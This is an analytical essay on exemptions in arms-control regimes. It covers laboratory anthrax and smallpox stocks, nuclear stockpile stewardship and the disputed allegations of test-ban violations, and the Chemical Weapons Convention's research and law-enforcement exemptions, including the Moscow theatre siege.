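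The Pentagon's review that July blamed unreliable methods for killing the spores and, above all, tests that failed to detect surviving spores. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that 17 of 33 supposedly dead samples from Dugway contained live spores. The reviewers found no single root cause. Inside Defense reported that staff appeared to have followed their own procedures correctly, but that the procedures were deficient. The reviewers also thought that scientists in general knew too little about how to kill these spores and confirm they were dead.

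A later Army investigation placed more blame on managers and found "a culture of complacency" at Dugway, where staff did not always follow the rules. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reports that the investigation faulted a former commander, William King, for playing down earlier incidents. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon's laboratories for dangerous germs had been "inspected irregularly or not at all". By March 2018 the Pentagon had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations, but it had no way to judge whether the changes worked.

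The Army concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. But the shipments put live anthrax in laboratories whose staff believed it was dead and had no reason to guard it. A thief there would have faced much weaker security than at Fort Detrick.

### Smallpox after eradication

Smallpox killed up to 30 per cent of those who caught it and, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following August, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox and later died. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that held the virus. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself during the outbreak. An official inquiry concluded that Parker had caught the laboratory's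 strain, probably through a ventilation duct, though the route remained uncertain. A court acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

The Birmingham laboratory was doing civilian research, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits along with protective work. After Parker's death, governments gave up or destroyed their smallpox stocks more quickly, and by the mid-1980s only two official collections were left. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other, originally in Moscow, has been at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk, since 1994.

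In 2014, US government scientists found six vials of smallpox in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. They had been there since the 1970s, according to National Geographic (2016). The CDC later grew live virus from two of the vials and destroyed all six in 2015, with observers from the World Health Organization (WHO) present. Nobody seems to have hidden the vials on purpose, but the United States had assured other countries for three decades that its only smallpox was in Atlanta, and no one in charge knew this was untrue.

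### The two authorised repositories

WHO oversees both collections of smallpox virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee, set up in 1999, that oversees all research using the live virus. Since 2007 WHO has also had a mandate from the World Health Assembly, its governing body, to inspect each site every two years and publish the results. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no comparable oversight or inspections.

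The inspections have not always kept to schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, though the pandemic may explain part of the gap. Inspectors usually come when a laboratory is shut down for maintenance, so they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. They check safety and security at a declared site and have no power to search a country for other stocks.

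That limit matters because VECTOR, one of the two places allowed to keep the virus, belonged to the Soviet network Biopreparat, which worked on smallpox as a weapon there, according to Ken Alibek. The arrangement is meant to prevent such work.

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), leaving increased biosafety and biosecurity risks for Americans because of WHO's role in overseeing the smallpox virus. WHO inspectors still visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May. They found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to follow up other points (WHO, 2026). The inspections have continued for now, but they depend on the consent of a government that no longer belongs to WHO.

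### Whether to destroy the virus

WHO planned to destroy both collections in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the United States and other developed countries pressed for a delay so that research could continue. In 1996 the Assembly set a new date of June 1999, then postponed it, and in 2002 it let the two repositories keep the virus for further research. In 2011 it postponed the decision until 2014, after Iran had led opposition to a plan backed by the United States and Russia, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*. The Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plans to review the question by 2029.

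The main argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that somebody else may have it. A government may hold a secret stock, and forgotten samples may turn up in another freezer. Scientists can test drugs and diagnostic kits against the real virus only if they have some. WHO's advisory committee agrees by consensus that the virus should be kept, and also cites the value of the research for dealing with mpox, a related disease.

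People who favour destroying the remaining smallpox virus, including the activist network People's Health Movement (*Smallpox eradication*), can point out that the authorised stocks could themselves cause an outbreak. Donald Henderson, who led WHO's eradication campaign, wanted the virus destroyed partly so that anyone found with it afterwards would have no excuse, whereas a Russian or American scientist who has it now may be doing authorised work.

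Genetic technology has weakened the cases for both destroying and keeping the two collections. Scientists can reconstruct some viruses from their published genetic sequences, as one country did with the Covid-19 virus before reporting a case of its own, according to WHO's advisory committee. Destroying the collections would therefore not rule out the return of smallpox. Governments would also lose less by destroying them than they once would have, because they might be able to recreate the virus if they needed it for research.

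Several of the reasons for keeping the virus have also lapsed. According to WHO slides, the research planned for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing dozens of samples in the two collections and adapting diagnostic tests. Sequencing a collection is a finite task, and each completed project should slightly weaken the case for keeping the live virus. However, new purposes have appeared, most recently research on mpox. Some are good, but the two governments that hold the virus also run the laboratories that propose the work.

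### Benefits and harms

Smallpox research has helped in fighting mpox. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, many countries used a vaccine that governments had paid to develop against a smallpox attack. The drug tecovirimat, which US regulators approved for smallpox in 2018, has been less useful. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it did not heal mpox patients' sores any faster than a placebo.

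It is harder to say how much of this depended on keeping live smallpox virus. The vaccine contains a weakened form of a different virus, and the main evidence that tecovirimat works came from animals infected with relatives of the smallpox virus. Research on the live virus added confidence that both would work against smallpox itself. Overall, the evidence makes a stronger case for smallpox preparedness than for keeping the two repositories.

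Biodefence laboratories also helped limit the damage in 2001. Scientists matched the anthrax in the first victim to the powder in the letters within a day of the start of the formal investigation, and a network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples by the end of the year. The FBI had no suitable laboratory of its own, so it took the Daschle letter to Fort Detrick, where Ivins was among the scientists who examined the powder. If the government is right that Ivins sent the letters, the institute was helping to investigate a crime by one of its own scientists.

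State weapons programmes have killed far more people than permitted stocks are known to have killed. The Sverdlovsk leak caused at least 66 deaths, while the 2001 anthrax letters caused five. Japan's programme in the Second World War killed thousands of people in China through experiments and attacks. If defensive research does even a little to deter such programmes or reduce the harm they do, it could easily have prevented more deaths than it has caused. But there is little direct evidence of this, because nobody can count the attacks that a vaccine deterred.

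One escape of smallpox from an authorised repository could also quickly change the comparison of deaths by killing more people than every incident described here. Routine smallpox vaccination ended decades ago, so most people now alive have no protection.

### Why the record gives no reliable rate

Past events give very little information about the risk of a deliberate attack with a permitted stock. If the 2001 letters are the only such attack since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, the rate is one in 51 years. Even if the risk had stayed constant throughout, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one attack every nine years to one every 2,000 years.

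The count is also doubtful. A study cited in one of the 2002 security reviews found 11 cases in which terrorists or other non-state groups had obtained germs from legitimate collections. Most of these cases did not lead to a well-known attack. Accidents are even harder to count. The Dugway shipments went unnoticed for more than a decade, and the Maryland vials for about four decades. Other accidents may remain undiscovered, particularly in countries that publish less than the United States.

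The risk of insider misuse has not stayed constant either. It depends on how many people can reach a germ and how likely each of them is to misuse it. If one cleared worker in 100,000 attempted an attack each year, a programme with 1,000 such workers would average one attempt a century, and a programme with 10,000 would average one a decade. Better screening lowers the risk from each worker, but the total can still rise if the workforce grows faster than the individual risk falls. If screening halves the individual risk while the workforce triples, the total rises by half. The same reasoning would apply to people with access to a retained enforcement AI.

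The anthrax letters led to a sharp rise in US biodefence spending and gave more people access to dangerous germs. By 2018 the country had 276 laboratories working with the most dangerous germs and toxins. Some of the new money paid for vaccines and safer buildings, so spending is only a rough guide to how many more people gained access. By contrast, the number of laboratories holding smallpox fell from many to two after the Birmingham outbreak, and nobody is known to have caught it from a laboratory since.

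## Nuclear stockpile stewardship under the test ban

Biodefence laboratories keep small samples of what the Biological Weapons Convention bans, but under the nuclear treaties five governments keep thousands of finished weapons, along with the factories and laboratories that maintain them. The exemptions that allow this are the five governments' special status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the freedom to maintain warheads under the test ban.

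### Two classes of state

The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept international inspection of their nuclear material, with an exception for naval reactor fuel. In return, the treaty offers them help with civil nuclear energy and a commitment to disarmament talks under Article VI.

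Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now caps the arsenal of any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 (DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

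When members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, many of them wanted a test ban in exchange. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. Its rules are the same for every state, but the freedom to maintain warheads without test explosions mostly benefits states that already had them.

### The exemption for peaceful explosions

Governments once allowed nuclear explosions for civil purposes. The United States carried out 27 between 1961 and 1973, mainly to dig craters and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 100. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share the benefits with members that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-weapon state would have to supply and control the device, because the drafters knew it could also be used as a weapon.

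India never joined the treaty. In May 1974 it set off a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Indian officials argued that this included peaceful explosions. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the rules on nuclear sales. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

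In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), a second treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful nuclear explosions. Without the second treaty, either side could have tested a larger weapon and claimed that the explosion was peaceful.

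China tried to keep an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions in the comprehensive test ban, but dropped the demand in June 1996. In return it got a clause that lets a future review conference reconsider the question, though any one member could block a change. The treaty bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, so nobody has to judge a government's reason for setting one off. States lost little by giving up peaceful explosions, because the civil projects had mostly been unprofitable and had left radioactive gas and soil behind. The nuclear-weapon states would have lost much more by giving up warhead maintenance.

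### How the ban came to mean zero

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty had banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The United States stopped its underground tests in 1992. When talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994, the nuclear-weapon states still hoped to be allowed some very small tests. The United States favoured a limit equal to about four pounds of TNT, Russia wanted about ten tons, and France wanted a few hundred tons. Each limit would have allowed the experiments that the country's own laboratories wanted to do. Governments without nuclear weapons objected that any such limit would let weapons development continue.

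In August 1995 an independent panel of scientists advised the US government that very small tests would add little to its confidence in existing warheads. France, which was under heavy criticism for resuming tests in the Pacific, announced its support for a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and President Bill Clinton did the same a day later. Britain, Russia and China accepted such a ban over the following year.

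The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion, so the zero-yield standard is an interpretation of the text. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes a State Department report that says the standard rules out "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the ban, the group's head, Daryl Kimball, maintains that all five nuclear-weapon states understand it this way. But a National Academies report cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Russia and China may regard some tests with yields just above zero as lawful.

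The treaty's procedures could help settle such a dispute, but the treaty is not in force. By late 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. It takes effect only once 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of these ratifications are missing: the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. For now, the ban rests on voluntary moratoria and on the general duty of signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

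### Three kinds of experiment

The zero-yield standard depends on how neutrons behave inside a piece of plutonium or uranium. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Suppose each generation of splits causes *k* times as many in the next. After *n* generations, the number of splits per generation is multiplied by *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction shrinks to about half of one per cent of its starting size after 50 generations. If *k* is 1.5, it grows more than 600 million times, and in a weapon 50 generations take less than a millionth of a second.

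In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress a sample of plutonium and measure how it behaves. They keep *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, below one, so any chain reaction dies away.

In a hydronuclear test, *k* rises above one for a moment, but the material flies apart before the reaction grows much. The United States secretly carried out such tests during an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961. According to *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), the nuclear energy they released never exceeded that of four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The chemical explosive in the device would have released far more. The zero-yield standard still forbids these tests because the chain reaction briefly sustains itself.

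A full explosion lets the reaction run until it releases energy equal to hundreds or thousands of tons of TNT, or far more.

A "zero yield" test ban still allows some release of nuclear energy. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to fuse hydrogen in a tiny capsule, releasing 3.15 megajoules, about four times as much as the largest of those hydronuclear tests. The United States considers this lawful because it involved no fission chain reaction, although some disarmament campaigners have argued that it was a small nuclear explosion. The limit is precise for physicists, but because it depends on the kind of reaction rather than the amount of energy, it is almost impossible for anyone outside the laboratory to see.

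### How the United States looks after its warheads

Stockpile stewardship means maintaining and assessing nuclear warheads without nuclear explosions. President Clinton set up the American programme in 1993, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs it.

Stewardship starts with surveillance. Every year technicians withdraw a few warheads of each type, take them apart and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical changes. They also remove the nuclear material from some weapons and fly them to test the remaining systems.

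They then replace what has worn out. Many warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years, so these warheads need regular refills. Batteries and other parts also have limited lives. Larger refurbishments, called life extension programmes, rebuild a whole warhead type to last decades longer. The plutonium cores are harder to replace because large-scale production ended in 1989, and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has only recently begun making them again for the stockpile.

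Scientists simulate the weapon on a supercomputer to find out whether an aged or altered part affects how it works. Miller, a former director of Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads, reports that computing power for this work has increased about ten-million-fold in 30 years. Designers in the testing era had to adjust their programs to fit each test. Modern programs can reproduce test results for broad families of warheads, often with little adjustment, though no single approach yet reproduces every past test. For decades, simulations of old tests seemed to show that energy was missing, and scientists found the explanation only under the stewardship programme.

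Simulations depend on new measurements. Some come from the National Ignition Facility, which creates temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. Others come from the subcritical experiments, which take place nearly 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025) quotes a Los Alamos physicist who calls these experiments "our only source of ground truth" on plutonium compressed by explosives. Workers put the plutonium and explosive in a steel vessel, X-ray it as it implodes, and then seal the vessel in a tunnel. Two new machines are under construction. ZEUS will fire neutrons into the plutonium to measure how close it comes to a sustained reaction. Scorpius, due in the early 2030s, will take a series of X-ray images of the last stage of an implosion, including in full weapon assemblies.

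The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report each year on the stockpile's condition and whether it needs a nuclear test. A common method compares margin with uncertainty. The real figures are secret, but in an invented example, a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy and is expected to deliver 130, so its margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 15, the margin is twice the uncertainty. If ageing cuts the expected output to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 18, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the component needs attention. According to Miller, every assessment so far has found that a nuclear test would not substantially reduce the remaining risk.

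The US government requested $4.2 billion for stewardship research and engineering in fiscal year 2026, $1.1 billion more than in its previous request. The wider weapons account, which includes production, grew from $8.8 billion in 2016 to about $19 billion in 2024. The United States had carried out 28 subcritical experiments by August 2014, and NNSA announced the 34th in May 2024, an average of fewer than one a year over that decade. The agency wants three a year by 2030. Los Alamos National Laboratory was preparing another series for early 2026.

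The US government also retains the ability to resume testing, and aims to be able to carry out an underground explosion within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. The Congressional Research Service notes that environmental and safety rules account for more of this delay than technical work does, and a president could waive those rules in a national emergency.

### What stewardship made possible

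President Jimmy Carter pulled back from a comprehensive test ban in the late 1970s, partly because advisers told him that existing weapons would become unreliable without tests. The stewardship programme gave later presidents an answer to that objection. Clinton made the programme a condition of American support for the treaty, and said he would be prepared to withdraw if the government could no longer certify a vital weapon without testing. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, when it needed a two-thirds majority. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the United States could keep its stockpile safe and reliable without periodic tests. The testing moratorium has survived under presidents who opposed the treaty, which would have been much less likely if the weapons laboratories had asked for tests.

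Maintaining the stockpile under the test ban has come with a large and growing weapons establishment. India refused to sign the treaty in 1996 partly because it let the nuclear-weapon states keep improving their arsenals in laboratories. American officials now say openly that stewardship tools also serve this purpose. One Los Alamos programme director told Gibson that "we are developing new designs" and would need subcritical experiments to test them. A private fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque is meant to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast and help check that new designs work, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026).

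Miller argues that stockpile stewardship is valid only while a design stays close to ones that the United States has already tested. He compares refurbished weapons to a restored 1980s Chevrolet, which is still an old car. The next warheads will differ in some details, and the laboratories will face harder questions about them. The United States carried out 1,054 tests before it stopped, so it has far more room for such changes than China, which carried out 45. The exemption therefore favours the United States even among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It may also weaken the ban over time, since some analysts fear that warheads with newer features will lead to demands to test them.

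### Whether warheads need testing

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argued in 2025 that stewardship is like putting an aircraft into service without flying it. The zero-yield standard rules out even scale-model tests and tests of whether a warhead would stay safe if its explosive went off at a single point by accident. Schneider also thinks the annual assessments have become partly political, because the laboratories that certify the programme depend on its budget.

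The history of testing lends him some support. A 1987 report to Congress, which Miller co-wrote, found that about a third of the weapon designs deployed since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, even though their designers had believed they would work. Miller now replies that many of these problems came from the early development of the modern stockpile and are extremely unlikely to arise today.

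Miller's stronger reply is that explosions never proved reliability in the way Schneider implies. The United States almost never tested a weapon in the form it would be used in, and instruments could record little of what happened inside it. Statistical reasoning also supports his argument. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon type fails less than one time in 100 would take about 300 successful tests of that type in a row, and no country has come close to that number. A few new tests could not provide such assurance either. The best remaining reason to conduct a test is that it might reveal a flaw shared by every warhead of one type.

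Neither side can prove its case in public because most of the evidence is classified. Schneider is right that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, but they would also receive money for new tests, and they lobbied for decades to continue testing. The 2002 panel gives Miller's view some outside support. Confidence should be highest for the old, refurbished designs and decrease as designs depart further from them.

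### President Trump's order to test

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing nuclear warheads. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests.

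Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said a few days later that there would be no nuclear blasts. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42* reported that the tests would involve the other parts of a weapon and would be on "new systems", and noted that NNSA already did such work. On this account, the order changed little. In February 2026, DiNanno gave a different explanation, saying that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. To match those, the United States would have to abandon the zero-yield standard.

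President Vladimir Putin had already said that Russia would respond in kind to any test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, warned that Russia and China would gain more from renewed testing because the United States has more test data and better computers. Experts interviewed for Defense News agreed that other countries would use the chance to catch up (Losey, 2025, *Experts*).

### The alleged tests

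The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has conducted nuclear weapons experiments with a yield above zero. It had also expressed concern about China, but DiNanno's speech was the first direct American accusation that China had broken the ban. He said China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. Russia and China deny testing. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that a Chinese spokesman called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

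The treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide monitoring network. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, reports two statements by the organisation's head, Robert Floyd. On 6 February he said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published remarks in which an ambassador cited the first statement to rebut the American charge. But the network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and Floyd (2026) put both events far below that level, so its data could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

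Other evidence is just as uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) places the two events more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal with some features of an explosion, but noted that earthquakes can produce the same pattern and that it could not determine the location precisely. The United States may have secret intelligence that points more clearly to a test, but it has not published any.

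Spaulding (2026) calculated in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that by 14 January the world had gone longer without a nuclear test than at any time since 1945. If DiNanno is right, China conducted a test during that period.

### Why small tests are hard to see

A large underground explosion produces a recognisable seismic signal and may leak radioactive gas. A small one produces a weaker signal that fewer stations pick up. It is also harder to tell apart from earthquakes, which become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and from blasts at mines and quarries.

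A tester can also weaken the signal by exploding the device inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock, instead of close to the rock. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that found this technique, called decoupling, reduces the signal by a factor of 70 in salt, but only 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. A 300-ton test there could therefore look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

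The State Department put the magnitude of the 2020 event at about 2.75. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. It gives a yield of about 5 tons for an ordinary explosion, or roughly 100 to 200 tons for a decoupled one. The formula is based on much larger tests, so the true yield could be several times higher or lower. The magnitude is consistent with both the American account and a small earthquake.

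Monitoring works better at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with those of past explosions and may be able to detect explosions of a few tons or less. However, no seismometer could distinguish a hydronuclear test from a lawful subcritical experiment, because the chemical explosive accounts for nearly all the shock in both. Satellite images do not help much either. They show new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, but the United States is also expanding its underground laboratory in Nevada.

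What a country could learn from a banned test depends on the test's yield. According to the 2012 report, hydronuclear tests help mainly with safety and a few simple designs, while tests between 100 tons and one kiloton can improve more advanced weapons. If the kind of experiment DiNanno attributed to Russia was hydronuclear, it would therefore matter much less than the preparations he described.

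### Inspections and visits

Once in force, the treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice and look for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and signs of a cavity. The United States is complaining about a suspected violation, but it shares the blame with China and Russia for blocking the best means of checking it, because it has not ratified the treaty.

Meanwhile, on 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests. "It takes nuclear expertise to detect nuclear activities," said Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, in a statement (NNSA, 2026). This verification argument for an exemption has some merit, since people who have designed weapons know what to look for. But the experiment used no nuclear explosive, and NORSAR studies the same signals in Norway, which has no nuclear weapons.

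American and Chinese officials have also been talking privately. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September Wall Street Journal report on talks about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the ban. In October, CNN reported that the two sides had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that the discussions had also touched on test sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) traces the idea of laboratory visits to China.

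Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, suggested in 2023 that countries could observe each other's subcritical experiments. Visitors with radiation detectors near the vessel could check that no sustained chain reaction took place, which nobody can confirm from a distance. They might also learn something about the host's warheads, so the two governments would first have to agree on what the instruments would be allowed to record.

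## Permitted toxic chemicals and uninspected submarine fuel

The test ban depends on a physical limit that outsiders can rarely check. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead limits the most dangerous toxic chemicals to quantities that inspectors can measure. It allows tear gas for policing but forbids it in war. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, make an exception for submarine fuel.

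### One tonne for research and defence

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. According to UK government (2016) guidance, the schedules roughly reflect the chemicals' importance in commerce and in chemical warfare. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and few other uses. It includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin.

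A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Law enforcement is not on this list, so police may not use nerve agents. The limits are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time. It may also acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether by making them, importing them or taking them from old weapons. Within that ceiling, the annex limits where production can take place:

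| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

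Reaction vessels at the single small-scale facility are also limited to 100 litres each, those above five litres may total no more than 500 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These rules slow down breakout. At roughly a kilogram per litre, a full batch would produce half a tonne at most, and usually much less because solvents take up space. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when it joined the convention in 2013, which would take at least 2,600 batches to make at a permitted facility.

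At least 180 days before a new facility opens, the government must send a description of it to the OPCW, the convention's implementing body, including an inventory and diagrams of its equipment. Each year the government reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used, moved and stored, and submits a forecast for the following year. For transfers between countries, both governments normally give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. To go undetected, a false report would therefore have to match earlier forecasts, other governments' records and the inspectors' measurements.

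Inspectors visit the declared facilities and can monitor them with instruments installed on site. Under the annex, they must verify that the small-scale facility's declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within one tonne. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they must also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. The stricter test of purpose therefore applies to the smaller sites, although the general rule that quantities must be justified covers all of them.

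The one-tonne ceiling protects much better against a secret military build-up at a declared site than against theft. One tonne is very little for an army. The convention's members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which they finished destroying in 2023. But terrorists can kill with far less than a tonne. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin.

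The exception for laboratories is also generous for the most potent poisons. A CIA official kept some saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin, after President Nixon ordered it destroyed. A medical research laboratory may make up to nine times that amount every year without any international declaration or inspection. This spares universities a lot of paperwork, but it weakens the claim that inspectors watch all production of the most dangerous chemicals.

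Numerical limits apply only to chemicals listed in the schedules. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and a local woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. The attack was illegal under the general purpose criterion, which covers unlisted poisons, but the production limits and declaration requirements did not apply because Novichoks were not then in any schedule. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in a change that took effect in 2020, and OPCW (2020) guidance explained what they then had to declare.

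Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack. Russia denied it, and one of its ambassadors pointed out that Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, was only a few miles away. Because the laboratory did protective work on nerve agents, Russia could suggest it as an alternative suspect, however implausible.

Routine inspections also miss undeclared sites. In Syria, inspectors found traces of nerve agents where the government had declared none. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A member that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a similar demand in return.

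### Tear gas in policing and war

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". A riot control agent is an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The most common is CS, a tear gas. Police may fire CS grenades at rioters, but members promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", which rules out dropping the same grenades into an enemy trench.

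Soldiers may legally use artillery in combat but not tear gas, partly because troops under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from nerve gas and may reply with something worse. Tear gas can also make other weapons deadlier. American forces in Vietnam used CS, a tear gas, to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels into the open, where they were easier to shoot.

Riot control agents have no tonnage limit. Governments must tell the OPCW which ones they hold, but not how much they have or where they keep it. The amount must be consistent with law enforcement, but police forces can plausibly claim to need a lot. Inspectors also have no declared total to check.

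The convention defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare". The United States has long maintained that its troops may use tear gas in war for certain defensive purposes, such as rescuing aircrew, if the president approves. Many other governments reject this reading. The word "including" is a bigger problem, because it suggests that law enforcement may involve chemicals other than riot control agents.

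### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Three days later, Russian security forces pumped an aerosol into the building to knock everyone out, then stormed it and killed all the militants. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the chemical, though some victims' groups put the death toll higher.

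Russia's health minister said that the substance was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but the government never published the formula. Scientists at Porton Down later tested clothing and urine from British survivors and found two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose of an opioid and help the patient breathe, but nobody could control how much each person in the crowded auditorium inhaled. Officials had not told the ambulance crews what the substance was, and rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke.

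The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas had not violated the right to life, but that the poor planning of the rescue had. It did not rule on whether Russia had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drugs do not fit the definition of a riot control agent well, since their effects could last for hours or be fatal. However, freeing hostages is law enforcement in the ordinary sense, so Russia could argue that the convention permitted the operation.

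Critics worried that this reading would let a government develop opioid aerosols and the means to spread them under the label of police work. An army could later use the same equipment in war. The convention's members could not agree on whether the release was lawful, even though everyone knew who had released the chemical, where and when.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 19 years to address the question raised by Russia's use of an incapacitating gas in the 2002 Moscow theatre siege. On 1 December 2021, they decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that the Convention's law enforcement exemption does not cover the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Russia and China voted against. A similar operation would now be much easier to call a violation, because a critic would only need to show that the police had used such a chemical as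 an aerosol.

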